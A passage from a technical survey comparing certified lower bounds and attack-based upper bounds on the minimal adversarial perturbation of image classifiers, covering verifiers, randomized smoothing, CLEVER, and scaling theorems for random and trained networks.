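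As with the exact solvers, smaller regions give tighter relaxations. In the one-pixel network, both units are off if the pixel's new value is at most 0.19. The relaxed margin is then exact and never falls below 0.01, which proves a lower bound of 0.19 instead of 0.1. Verifiers therefore usually test one radius at a time and report the largest at which the proof succeeds.

Branch and bound, the method behind the exact solvers, can tighten the lower bound further. It can stop at any time and still return a valid bound, which is the smallest of the bounds for its current cases. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) tests its method on widely used benchmarks, with MNIST networks of 512 and 1,024 neurons and CIFAR-10 networks of 3,172 to 6,756.

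### Why randomised smoothing certifies a different classifier

Randomised smoothing works with much larger networks. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, runs the original network on each, and returns the most frequent class. This procedure is a new classifier. If the most frequent class has probability p > ½ under noise of standard deviation s, the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every ℓ2 perturbation shorter than

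$$s\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Since p has to come from random samples, the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty.

*On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks* (Brau, Rossolini et al., 2023) points out that the smoothing proof does not cover the original network. Suppose a network with one input changes its answer only in a strip between 0.010 and 0.011 away from x, so its boundary distance is 0.010. Noise with s = 0.5 lands in the strip about 0.08% of the time, so p is about 0.9992 and the certified radius is about 1.6. That radius applies to the smoothed network's boundary, so a smoothing certificate and an attack on the original network do not bracket the same distance.

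### The gap in 2019

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, showed that many existing methods relax each layer separately, and that their bounds can be no tighter than those from the best possible relaxation of that kind. To see how much relaxations could improve, they computed this best relaxation for a range of networks, using more than 22 years of processor time.

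The ℓ∞ experiments used ten images from each dataset and bisection to find a certified lower bound and a PGD upper bound on each image's minimal distance. On normally and adversarially trained MNIST networks, the PGD distances were 1.5 to 5 times the certified ones. The ratio was below 1.5 on MNIST networks trained to have tight relaxations, and between 1.5 and 2 on all the CIFAR-10 networks. The best relaxation gave only slightly better bounds than one that needed much less computation.

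If the upper bound is 5 times the lower bound, the perturbation found by the attack could be anywhere from 0 to 400% larger than the true minimum. Salman and colleagues' measurements of adversarial error help to show whether the upper or lower bound was loose. The table covers MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 units. The exact solver had an hour per image, and the table gives a range where it ran out of time.

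| Training | ℓ∞ radius | Error found by PGD | Error according to the exact solver | Upper bound from the best relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43% to 48.67% | 65.70% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25% to 34.37% | 61.59% |
| For tight relaxations | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% |
| For tight relaxations | 0.3 | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% |

On the adversarially trained network, the error bounds from PGD and the relaxation differ by 46 percentage points, and the relaxation's looseness accounts for at least 27 of them. In the last row, PGD gives the looser bound, 2.6 points below the true error, while the relaxation's is 0.3 points above it. These are errors at a fixed radius, so they do not directly explain the ratios between distances on the ten images.

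### The gap in 2025 and 2026

Verifiers have improved since then, but the gap between lower and upper bounds remains wide for adversarially trained and convolutional networks. In a 2025 study, Bosman and colleagues measured the gap between the largest ℓ∞ radius they could prove safe and the smallest at which a verifier found a perturbation that changed the predicted class. Each query could take up to an hour, and the average gap covers only images for which at least one query finished.

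| Network | Training | Average gap | Images with no finished query |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | Ordinary | 0.003 | 0% |
| MNIST, fully connected | Adversarial | 0.003 | 0% |
| MNIST, small convolutional | Ordinary | 0.012 | 0% |
| MNIST, small convolutional | Adversarial | 0.037 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | Ordinary | 0.007 | 22% |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | Adversarial | 0.046 | 47% |

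Radii were tested in steps of 0.002 on MNIST and 0.004 on CIFAR-10, so the gap between the bounds could not be smaller than one step. The gaps on the fully connected MNIST network are close to this minimum. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the average gap is about 12/255, wider than the 8/255 radius used in training. A stronger attack might lower some of the upper bounds, but it would not raise the certified lower bounds.

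Both the lower and upper bounds can contribute to the gap. *E-Globe* (2026) compared bounds on the smallest margin within a fixed radius. On ten MNIST images, bound propagation became much less accurate as the ℓ∞ radius grew from 0.01 to 0.1. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, PGD's estimates of the smallest margin often had optimality gaps above 0.2, while a slower search based on nonlinear programming stayed below 0.005. PGD therefore often failed to find the worst perturbation within the radius, though its estimates of the minimal adversarial distance need not be equally poor.

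Progress has been slower for ℓ2 perturbations. One difficulty is that verifiers often bound each value in a layer separately, which amounts to using a box. In d dimensions, the smallest box around an ℓ2 ball of radius r has corners at distance r√d from its center, or 28r for an MNIST image, so it includes many combinations of values that no allowed perturbation can produce.

Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, report that tight ℓ2 verification had worked only for networks trained to have small Lipschitz constants. Their method approximates the set of possible ReLU inputs more closely. On five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks without such training, it raised verified accuracy by 17% to 57.5% over the best earlier methods, and by 27% to 63.5% with branch and bound. Because the networks had not changed, much of the earlier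 gap between lower and upper bounds came from loose lower bounds, not weak attacks. Chiu and colleagues still call tight ℓ2 verification an open challenge.

**ℓ0 perturbations.** An MNIST image has about 2.4 × 10¹² possible sets of five pixels, but there is no need to check each one once bound propagation has produced a linear lower bound on the margin. If the five most harmful pixels can lower this bound by 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, no set of five can lower it by more than 0.8, so an image whose bound starts at 0.9 is safe against any five-pixel change.

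If this bound is too loose, *FocusBranch* divides the sets into groups, for example by fixing one of the changed pixels, and computes a tighter bound for each group. It passes any unresolved cases to a mixed-integer solver. It verified 641 of 740 cases on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (a similar dataset of clothing images), while the strongest earlier verifier solved 375. These counts exclude images with a known adversarial example that changes at most five pixels, and the two networks that were too hard to test with five changed pixels.

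Since the ℓ0 distance is a whole number, the lower and upper bounds can meet exactly. The verification tests first ran the σ-zero attack to find the smallest known number of pixels that changed each image's class. On one convolutional MNIST network, this number was 4, 5 or 6 for 22 images. *FocusBranch* proved that one pixel fewer was never enough, so the attack had found the exact minimum for all 22. On another MNIST network, *FocusBranch* verified only 60% of the remaining images at six pixels, so many of the larger distances are still uncertain. Its evidence on CIFAR-10 is limited to the few three-pixel cases described earlier.

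### CLEVER and the dispute over it

The Lipschitz bound would be easy to apply to large networks if a few samples were enough to find the steepest slope. CLEVER, which Weng and colleagues introduced in the 2018 paper that gives the bound above, estimates the slope statistically. For each wrong class it works as follows:

1. Draw 1,024 random points within radius R of the image, compute the size of the margin's gradient at each, and keep the largest.
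2. Repeat this 500 times.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 maxima. This distribution has a finite upper end, which serves as the estimate of L_k.
4. Divide the margin at the image by this estimate, and cap the result at R.

The largest slope in a sample can be smaller than the true maximum, and using it directly would make the bound too large. The fitted distribution is meant to correct for this. Under extreme value theory, if the distribution of sample maxima converges as the samples grow, its limit belongs to one of three families. Only the reverse Weibull family has a finite upper end, which suits a bounded slope.

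The scores were usually below the attack distances. On a convolutional MNIST network, the mean ℓ2 score was 0.72 and the mean Carlini-Wagner distance was 1.50. On the corresponding CIFAR-10 network, the figures were 0.072 and 0.195. But on an undefended CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer, with the second most likely class as the target, the mean score was 0.60, while Carlini-Wagner found perturbations with a mean length of 0.26. The true mean distance was therefore at most 0.26, less than half the supposed lower bound.

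Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample rounds each pixel to one of a set of levels before passing it to an ordinary network. The gradient is then zero almost everywhere, so CLEVER's estimate of the network's sensitivity to its input is close to zero.

CLEVER assumes a function with a finite Lipschitz constant, but rounding jumps from one level to the next, so Goodfellow replaces the jumps with very steep ramps. Suppose a network has one input and the ramps cover a hundred-millionth of its range. The chance that at least one of CLEVER's 512,000 samples lands on a ramp is then about 0.5%. If they all miss, the score reaches its cap, even though rounding to 8-bit levels hardly moves the decision boundary. Using the true Lipschitz constant would give a valid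 bound, but it would be close to zero because the ramps make the constant about a hundred million times larger.

Goodfellow also argued that numerical rounding can cause the same failure unintentionally, for example when units saturate, and that CLEVER gives no warning when this happens.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied with four points:

- CLEVER uses logits, so a saturated softmax does not affect it.
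- It samples many points around the image, so it can often escape a small region where gradients are masked.
- Its users have full access to the network and compute gradients by backpropagation, not from small differences in the output.
- If the network contains a rounding step, CLEVER can use BPDA, which ignores that step when it computes the gradient.

They tested the last point on a large ImageNet network with the second most likely class as the target. The mean score was 0.142 without a defence, 0.102 with coarser rounding of the colours and 0.115 with JPEG compression. With BPDA, masking the gradients no longer raised the score.

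This answers the objection when the user knows which component masks the gradients, a case in which Goodfellow had already acknowledged that CLEVER might give reasonable estimates. The estimate is still not a proof, and the reply offers no way to detect masking from an unknown cause.

Later comparisons suggest that CLEVER's estimate is often good but occasionally very wrong. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) checked its Lipschitz constants against a method with guaranteed error bounds and found them about 1% too low on average. For a network with 3,000 neurons, however, CLEVER gave about 127 at one point in training and less than 4 at all other points. The 127 was wrong, but only the guaranteed method revealed this. That error would make the distance look too small, which is safer than making it look too large. CLEVER is useful for spotting networks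 that need a closer look, but its score cannot serve as a certified lower bound.

### Bounding the error of an attack near the boundary

Brau and colleagues take a different approach and prove how far a particular distance estimate can be from the truth. Their method computes the gradient once, at the original image, and follows a straight line in that direction until the class changes. Let t(x) be the length of the line. For a suitable constant ρ between √2 and 2, they prove that

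$$\frac{t(x)}{\rho}<d_2^*(x)\le t(x)$$

for every image closer to the boundary than some radius σ(ρ). The excess is then less than ρ − 1. One value they study is ρ ≈ 1.46, which limits it to 46%.

The proof requires a smooth margin function, a boundary that stays within a bounded region, and a gradient that is nowhere zero on the boundary. It also ignores the pixel range. The radius σ is large if the gradient near the boundary is large compared with the margin's second derivatives, so that the gradient's direction changes slowly. For a linear classifier, σ has no limit. ReLU networks are not smooth, but Brau and colleagues argue that in practice one can treat them as rounded versions of smooth functions.

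Computing σ requires knowing the derivatives throughout a region around the boundary, which is impractical for a deep network. If σ were known, a value of t below σ would show that the image is close enough to the boundary, since d* is never larger than t. With σ = 0.13 and t = 0.12, for example, d* would lie between 0.082 and 0.12.

Brau and colleagues therefore estimated σ from test images, as the smallest distance at which t was more than ρ times too large. With ρ ≈ 1.46, the estimate was 0.59 for MNIST and 0.13 for a CIFAR-10 ResNet. Only 852 CIFAR-10 images were within 0.13 of the boundary, and the estimate failed for one of them, where an attack found a perturbation shorter than t/ρ. The "true" distances were the smallest found by three attacks. If those were too large, t looked more accurate than it was, and the estimate of σ may also be too large. The theorem explains why gradients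 work well near a regular boundary, but it does not certify a real network when σ is estimated this way.

In the same study, t/ρ exceeded the best attack distance for 0.12% of the nearby CIFAR-10 images, and CLEVER's score exceeded it for 49%. But CLEVER used only 20 gradient evaluations per class in this test, instead of its usual 512,000. The result shows that CLEVER is unreliable with very few samples, but is only weak evidence about its normal performance.

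### How verified distances vary across images

The most precise brackets come from Bosman and colleagues' 12 fully connected MNIST networks with ordinary training. On 11 of the 12, the ℓ∞ distances were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms follow a bell curve. Most images have fairly small distances and a few have much larger ones. If the median were 0.05 and the logarithms had a standard deviation of 0.5, 95% of the distances would lie between 0.019 and 0.133, and the mean would be 13% above the median.

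Bosman and colleagues suggest that this regularity could let researchers estimate a network's robustness from fewer images. But with about 96 images per network, their test could easily miss moderate departures from the log-normal shape. They also don't know what causes the pattern. It did not hold on the test images for two fully connected MNIST architectures after adversarial training, or for two convolutional MNIST networks with ordinary training. The brackets were wide on the convolutional networks, so the shape there may partly reflect where the verifier ran out of time.

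As on RobustBench, the ranking of the networks depends on the radius. At a radius of 0.012, one network classified 100% of its training images robustly and another 93%. At 0.04, the order reversed, with 49% for the first and 66% for the second. These percentages exclude images that the network misclassified before any perturbation.

An image that is hard to perturb on one network tends to be hard to perturb on others, but only loosely. Across pairs of networks, the rank correlation between the images' adversarial distances averaged 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images, and for one pair it was only 0.13 on test images. A distance proved on one network is therefore a poor substitute for lower and upper bounds on another.

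## Testing the scaling predicted for random networks

Several theories predict how far an image should be from the decision boundary. An attack can test only some of these predictions, because it gives only an upper bound on the true distance d*. An attack distance below L refutes a theorem that d* is at least L, but a distance above L does not confirm it. For example, if L is 0.5, an attack distance of 0.6 is compatible with a true distance of 0.3. For a theorem that d* is at most U, an attack distance below U confirms it for that image, but a distance above U is inconclusive, because a better attack might still get below U.

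Certified lower bounds can settle the remaining cases. A certified bound above L confirms the first theorem for that image, and one above U refutes the second.

Most of these theorems hold only with high probability, so a single image cannot refute them. If a theorem guarantees d* ≥ L for at least 90% of random networks, an attack must find adversarial perturbations smaller than L on clearly more than 10% of them to refute it.

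Many theorems also leave out the constants, so a prediction that the distance shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of input values (d in the earlier formulas), sets no limit at any particular n. Researchers test the prediction by attacking networks at many values of n and measuring the slope of distance against n on logarithmic axes. If the attack always overestimates the distance by 20%, the line shifts up but its slope stays the same. But if the overestimate grows from 10% at n = 100 to 100% at n = 10,000, a constant distance will seem to grow like n^0.13.

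### The distance in a wide random network

De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks*, studied untrained networks whose weights and biases are drawn at random from normal distributions. The sign of the network's single output determines the class. They proved that for any fixed image, with high probability over the random weights, the distance to the classification boundary is at least about 1/√n of the image's norm, up to logarithmic factors, where n is the input dimension. The theorem applies in the limit where every hidden layer has infinitely many channels (the parallel values it computes at each image position), and it allows almost any mix of convolutional layers, fully connected layers, pooling and skip connections.

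A random linear classifier shows where 1/√n comes from. Let each of its 3,072 weights be a standard normal draw, and let the image have uniformly random values between 0 and 1, which gives it an ℓ2 norm of about 32. The score w·x is then normal with standard deviation 32, so its typical (median) size is about 21.6. Dividing by the dual norms of the weights, and ignoring the pixel range, gives these typical distances:

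- **ℓ2:** 21.6 / 55.4 ≈ 0.39
- **ℓ∞:** 21.6 / 2,451 ≈ 0.009
- **ℓ1:** 21.6 / 3.7 ≈ 5.8

Now double the image's height and width, so that n is four times as large. The score doubles. The ℓ2 norm of the weights also doubles, so the ℓ2 distance stays the same. Their ℓ1 norm quadruples, so the ℓ∞ distance halves. The largest single weight hardly changes, so the ℓ1 distance nearly doubles. De Palma and colleagues' lower bounds for deep random networks scale in the same way, up to logarithmic factors:

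| Norm | Distance to the boundary | Norm of the image | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | Grows like √n | Grows like n | 1/√n |
| ℓ2 | Constant | Grows like √n | 1/√n |
| ℓ∞ | Shrinks like 1/√n | Constant | 1/√n |

The proof starts with the ℓ1 result. The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ results follow because a perturbation's ℓ1 norm is at most √n times its ℓ2 norm and at most n times its ℓ∞ norm.

### How the proof works

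In the infinite-width limit, a random network becomes a Gaussian process, which is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. The output at an image x has a standard deviation of at least C‖x‖₂ for some constant C, so it is usually far from zero. The difference between the outputs at two images has a standard deviation of at most MC times their Euclidean distance, so the output changes slowly. The architecture determines M, which is the square root of the number of pixels in the image divided by the number of positions left just before the network flattens its values into one list.

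The proof then goes as follows:

1. Fix the output at x, say at a positive value a. Around x, the function is an average part that stays close to a, plus a random fluctuation. The class can change only where the fluctuation is at least as large as the average part.
2. Use Dudley's theorem to bound the expected size of the largest fluctuation within ℓ1 distance r of x. This theorem needs the number of small Euclidean balls that can cover the region.
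3. Use the Borell-TIS inequality to show that the largest fluctuation is rarely much above its expected size, which is at most MCr times a logarithmic factor.
4. Conclude that a boundary within distance r requires a to be unusually small, and average over a. The probability of this is at most roughly Mr/‖x‖₂ times the logarithmic factor.

Starting with ℓ1 keeps the covering number small. With n = 3,072, about 10¹⁵ Euclidean balls of radius ½ are enough to cover the ℓ1 ball of radius 1, whereas covering the Euclidean ball of radius 1 would take at least 2³⁰⁷², or about 10⁹²⁵.

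### What the bound guarantees

If q is the allowed probability of failure, the theorem rules out any boundary within ℓ1 distance

$$r=\frac{q\,\|x\|_2}{M\,B},\qquad B=2+\frac{4}{\sqrt{\pi}}\Big(3\,[\ln(4n)]^{1/2}+2\,[\ln(2n)]^{1/2}\ln(n)\Big).$$

M = 4 fits a network that halves the image's height and width twice, from 32 by 32 to 8 by 8. With n = 3,072, ‖x‖₂ = 32 and q = 0.5, B is then about 130, so r = 16/520 ≈ 0.031. For at least half of all such networks, no perturbation with an ℓ1 norm below 0.031 changes the class.

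That amounts to changing only one of the 3,072 colour values by just under eight 8-bit steps. The image's ℓ1 norm is about 1,536, so the guaranteed fraction is 0.00002, or about 900 times smaller than 1/√n. The ℓ2 guarantee is 0.0006 and the ℓ∞ guarantee is 0.00001.

The random linear classifier shows how loose the constant is. It satisfies the theorem's conditions with M = 1, which gives a guarantee of 0.12, but the median distance is about 5.8. De Palma and colleagues acknowledge that their constant is not sharp, because neither Dudley's theorem nor their estimate of the covering number is sharp.

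In the example, therefore, only a median ℓ1 distance below 0.031 would refute the bound. Medians of 0.1 and 10 would both be compatible with it. The experiments test how the distance scales with n, but provide almost no evidence about the constant.

The theorem's second part concerns a single direction chosen without looking at the weights. With the same numbers, at least half of the networks keep the same class for the first 4.5 units of ℓ2 distance in that direction, which is 14% of the image's norm. This percentage does not shrink as n grows, so the boundary can be close to an image but much farther away in most directions.

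### Attacks on random networks

For each input size, De Palma and colleagues generated 200 random networks and attacked each on 10 random images. For each norm, they ran several attacks from the Foolbox library with varied settings and kept the smallest perturbation. The ℓ2 attacks, for example, were Carlini-Wagner, DDN and the Basic Iterative Method.

The median distances followed the predictions closely from about n = 100 upwards, growing like √n in ℓ1, staying constant in ℓ2 and shrinking like 1/√n in ℓ∞. The main experiment used a small residual network, and three other architectures gave similar results. The residual network had only 32 to 128 channels per layer, so the infinite-width theory seems to work well for networks of ordinary width.

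The attack distances are upper bounds on the boundary distance, and they scale in the same way as the theorem's lower bound. If this continues as n grows, the ratio of attack distance to true distance can grow by at most a logarithmic factor, because the theorem limits how fast the true distance can fall.

This argument is weak over a limited range of n, because the guarantee is so far below the measured distances that the excess could change a lot without violating the theorem. Between n = 100 and n = 10,000, an excess that grew from zero to 58% would change the measured exponent by 0.1. De Palma and colleagues did not compare their attacks with an exact solver or certified bounds, so they could not rule out such growth.

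### What changed after training

The theorem does not cover trained networks, but De Palma and colleagues attacked some, using the same residual architecture on two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10. The MNIST networks distinguished odd digits from even ones. For CIFAR-10, one class combined airplanes, birds, deer, frogs and ships, and the other combined the remaining five categories. They trained 250 networks for each comparison and attacked each one on 20 images, using the ℓ1 norm.

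| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 99.8% | 98.8% |
| Test accuracy | 99.4% | 82.5% |
| Distance for dataset images, compared with random networks | About the same | Smaller by roughly half an order of magnitude |
| Distance for random images, compared with random networks | Smaller | Smaller |

Attack error alone is unlikely to explain this drop of half an order of magnitude, or a factor of about three. For the true distance to have stayed the same, the attack distance on random networks would have to be at least three times the true minimum. Later work showed that random networks are nearly linear around a typical image, so attacks should work well on them.

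The MNIST result is less certain. If training reduced the true distance by 20% but also made the attack distances 25% too large, the measured distance would not change. On very small MNIST networks with ordinary training, the distances found by Marro and Lombardi's attack pool were only 1.5 to 4.5% above the exact minimum on average, an error that would be too small to matter here. But those distances were in the ℓ∞ norm, and ℓ1 attacks can be much less reliable, as the large effect of extra restarts on FAB showed.

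Neither result tests the 1/√n scaling for trained networks, because the two datasets differ not only in n but also in their images, their classes and how well the networks learned them. A proper test would vary n and keep the rest fixed. The experiment shows only that, for these two tasks and this architecture, training did not change the measured distance by a factor of ten.

The proof bounds the probability that a boundary lies within distance r of an image by a multiple of r, so De Palma and colleagues expected the share of images with an adversarial example within that distance to grow linearly with r. It did for random images, except those farthest from the boundary. For training and test images, the growth was linear only in the middle of the range of distances. Very few of these images were close to the boundary, which De Palma and colleagues attribute to the networks' high confidence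 on them.

They offer three explanations for the effects of training:

- MNIST digits all have the same black background and roughly the same size, so a network can easily keep them far from its boundary. CIFAR-10 photographs vary much more.
- The CIFAR-10 networks overfitted, as the gap of 16.3 percentage points between training and test accuracy shows. They may rely on noise-like signals that a small perturbation can change.
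- Networks trained by gradient descent are less robust than networks trained by Bayesian inference, which should behave more like random ones.

The last explanation comes from an argument about Bayesian training. Suppose a random network generates the correct labels, and training then draws a function at random from those that agree with the training labels. Averaged over all possible labellings, this function has the same distribution as a fresh random network, so the distance guarantee carries over. Gradient descent does not draw functions this way, but De Palma and colleagues used it for both datasets, so this difference alone cannot explain why only the CIFAR-10 images moved closer to the boundary. They did not test the three explanations separately.

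They conjecture that a similar guarantee holds for networks trained by gradient descent, provided the training labels look typical of what the random initial network could have produced. The condition is necessary because a dataset could contain two nearly identical images with different labels, and a network that fits both must have a boundary in the small gap between them.

### Later results on random networks

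A series of theorems proves the other half of the scaling, that small adversarial perturbations exist. The first, in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, applies to networks whose layers shrink in width and puts the perturbations' ℓ2 length at about ‖x‖₂/√n, up to logarithmic factors.

Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, removed the requirement that layers shrink. For a network of fixed depth, with widths that do not differ too extremely, they proved that a single gradient step changes the class with probability at least 1 − q. The step's length satisfies

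$$\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\|x\|_2}\le c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/q)}{n}} .$$

Their proof shows that if ‖x‖₂ = √n, the output at x is at most a constant, the gradient there is at least a constant, and the gradient hardly changes in a large ball around x. The network is therefore almost linear in that ball, and a step of constant length along the gradient is enough to cross zero.

The constant c grows exponentially with depth. Bartlett and colleagues also showed that a random ReLU network can be so deep that its output is almost the same for every input, which leaves it with no adversarial examples.

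Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, proved a similar result for fully connected networks of any width. It includes the Gaussian processes that arise at infinite width, so it applies in the same limit as De Palma and colleagues' lower bound. A single gradient step of fixed length succeeds with a probability that can be made as close to 1 as desired by choosing a longer step. For these networks, theory now gives upper and lower limits of order 1/√n, apart from logarithmic factors, without attack experiments.

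Montanari and Wu also point out a possible problem with deep networks. Bartlett and colleagues' very deep network assigns every input to the same class. If a deep random network instead assigns a substantial share of inputs to each class, adversarial examples must exist near typical inputs. But the function becomes rougher with depth, so one gradient step is less likely to find them. The amount by which an attack overestimates the true distance could therefore grow with depth even if the distance itself does not.

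Convolutional networks took longer to analyse. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, proved that adversarial examples exist in random convolutional ReLU networks of constant depth and any width, but the proof gives no way to find them. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that a single gradient step of constant ℓ2 length finds one with probability at least 95%. If most input values are well away from zero, that length is again about ‖x‖₂/√n. Their proof requires a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU, but they conjecture that the result holds there too.

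Both convolutional theorems require the number of channels, including in the input, to be large compared with the logarithm of the image size. A CIFAR-10 image has only three channels, and the natural logarithm of its 3,072 values is about 8, so strictly speaking neither theorem covers it. De Palma and colleagues' experiments used three-channel inputs and are better evidence for networks that classify these images.

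### Training that stays close to the random start

A network whose weights barely change during training should keep some of the properties it had at random. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) proves that vulnerability to small perturbations is one such property for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. In lazy training, each hidden unit's weights stay within a distance C₀/√m of their random starting values, where m is the number of hidden units and C₀ is a constant. With high probability, one gradient step of length about ‖x‖₂/√n changes the class for any network in this region. This holds however training found the weights, so adversarial training within the region does not help.

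Wang and colleagues tested this on the MNIST digits 0 and 1, shrinking the images to get seven values of n between 25 and 784. This is close to the test missing from De Palma and colleagues' experiments with trained networks, because n changes while the digits stay the same. All the networks had a test error below 1%. For each test image, they found the smallest step along the gradient that changed the class. The length of this step relative to the image's norm closely followed 1/√n.

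The theorem gives an upper limit, so attack distances can support it directly. But the networks did not meet all its conditions. At n = 784, the theorem requires at least n^2.4 hidden units, about 8.8 million, and the widest network had 100,000. The scaling seems to hold even in networks much narrower than the proof requires.

When Wang and colleagues let the weights move further from their starting values, the gradient step had to be longer. The boundary may have moved further from the input, or the gradient may have pointed less directly toward the nearest boundary point.

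Wang and colleagues then trained networks adversarially on images scaled to an ℓ2 norm of 1 and attacked them with PGD. At m = 1,000, with the weights kept close to their starting values, accuracy dropped sharply at a perturbation size of about 5/√n, which is 0.18 for n = 784. Slightly above that size, PGD fooled the network on every image. At n = 784 and a perturbation size of 0.2, networks whose weights could move further than about 25/√m resisted PGD completely. Training may therefore be able to move the decision boundary further from the images than is typical in random networks. PGD's failure does not prove this, however, and they did not compute certified bounds for these networks.

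### Data in a low-dimensional subspace

Part of a network can remain random even after long training. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, considered training images that all lie in a linear subspace with fewer dimensions than the input. Each gradient update to a first-layer unit is a weighted sum of training images, so it also lies in that subspace. The part of the unit's weights perpendicular to the subspace therefore keeps its random starting value throughout training.

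Melamed and colleagues proved that a perturbation in those directions can change the class. Let ℓ be the number of perpendicular dimensions, m the number of hidden units and N(x) the size of the output. Let k be the number of units that are active at x and favour the other class. With high probability, a perturbation exists with

$$\|\delta\|_2\le 8\sqrt2\;N(x)\,\frac{m}{k}\,\sqrt{\frac{n}{\ell}} .$$

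If ℓ and k are fixed fractions of n and m, and the output grows only logarithmically with n, this is nearly constant in ℓ2 norm. It is again about 1/√n relative to a typical image's norm.

Real images come fairly close to the assumption. In MNIST, 153 of the 784 dimensions account for 95% of the variance, as do 216 of the 3,072 in CIFAR-10. But the remaining 5% also affects training, so the weights in the other directions change somewhat.

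The theorem also requires ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1) ln(m²n), which allows at most three hidden units for MNIST and eight for CIFAR-10 if we count only the dimensions outside that 95%. For a three-unit MNIST network with N(x) = 1 and k = 1, the bound is about 38, although no two MNIST images can be more than 28 apart. An attack could easily find a smaller perturbation, but that would be little evidence of whether the theorem describes the cause.

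A more useful prediction from the mechanism is that starting with smaller weights, or penalizing large ones, should shrink the leftover random part and make the network more robust in those directions. Melamed and colleagues proved this for their setting, and their experiments suggest that it may also apply to deeper networks.

### Trained networks at different resolutions

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) ran the widest test of scaling on trained networks so far in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. They resized the images in three datasets to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side and trained separate networks at each resolution. Two of the datasets were Food-30, which contains photographs of 30 kinds of food, and ResynthDB, where the network identifies which AI image generator made a picture. For each network, they measured the mean squared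 change per input value enough to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

Increasing the image side from 64 to 400 pixels multiplies n by 39. If the ℓ2 distance stayed constant, as in random networks, the mean squared change would fall by the same factor. For the most robust network at each resolution, this change fell by a factor of about 6 on Food-30 and over 20 on ResynthDB. The next table expresses the results for some individual networks as an exponent a, where the relative distance shrinks like 1/nᵃ.

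| Network | Dataset | Fall in mean squared change | Exponent a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-network prediction | – | 39 times | 0.50 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | Food-30 | 5.6 times | 0.23 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | Food-30 | 7.8 times | 0.28 |
| MobileNet, ordinary training | Food-30 | 28 times | 0.45 |
| EfficientNet, ordinary training | ResynthDB | 8.4 times | 0.29 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | ResynthDB | 132 times | 0.67 |

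Higher resolution made all these networks easier to fool, but at very different rates. With ordinary training, ResNet-50 had an exponent of 0.28 on one dataset and 0.67 on the other, so the task seems to matter at least as much as the number of inputs.

The attack may account for some of the spread. It was a form of PGD with no effective limit on perturbation size, which moved away from the original image in small steps and stopped at the first misclassified point. Like DeepFool, it did not then try to shorten the perturbation. If the true exponent were 0.5, the attack would have to inflate distances 2.7 times as much at 400 pixels as at 64 to produce the measured 0.23. That is a large difference, but DeepFool's errors on deep networks were larger.

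An exponent of 0.67 is harder to dismiss, because the attack found those small perturbations at 400 pixels. A true exponent of 0.5 could look like 0.67 only if the distances found at 64 pixels were at least 83% too long. If the trend is real and continues to higher resolutions, the distance will eventually fall below any fixed multiple of ‖x‖₂/√n, so a guarantee like the one for random networks could not hold for this kind of trained network. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the vulnerability comes mainly from the geometry of high-dimensional data or from the networks' architecture.

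## Testing limits predicted from the data distribution

Some theorems use the distribution of images, rather than the weights of a random network, to show that no classifier can keep its boundary far from most images. They put an upper limit on the boundary distance, so an attack distance below the limit is consistent with them. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, attack distances are usually far below the limits, so either the classifiers are less robust than they could be or the limits are too high.

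### How an error region comes close to almost every image

Suppose a classifier gets 1% of all images wrong. An attacker can turn any image within distance ε of a misclassified point into an error. The adversarial error at ε is therefore the probability of the error region after it has expanded by ε in every direction. Write μ(E) for the probability that a random image lies in region E, and E_ε for the expanded region. A classifier with an error of at least α then has an adversarial error of at least

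$$h(\alpha,\varepsilon)=\inf\{\mu(E_\varepsilon):\ \mu(E)\ge\alpha\}.$$

If h is close to 1 even for small α and ε, the distribution is concentrated. This means that every region of noticeable probability, whatever its shape, is close to nearly every image.

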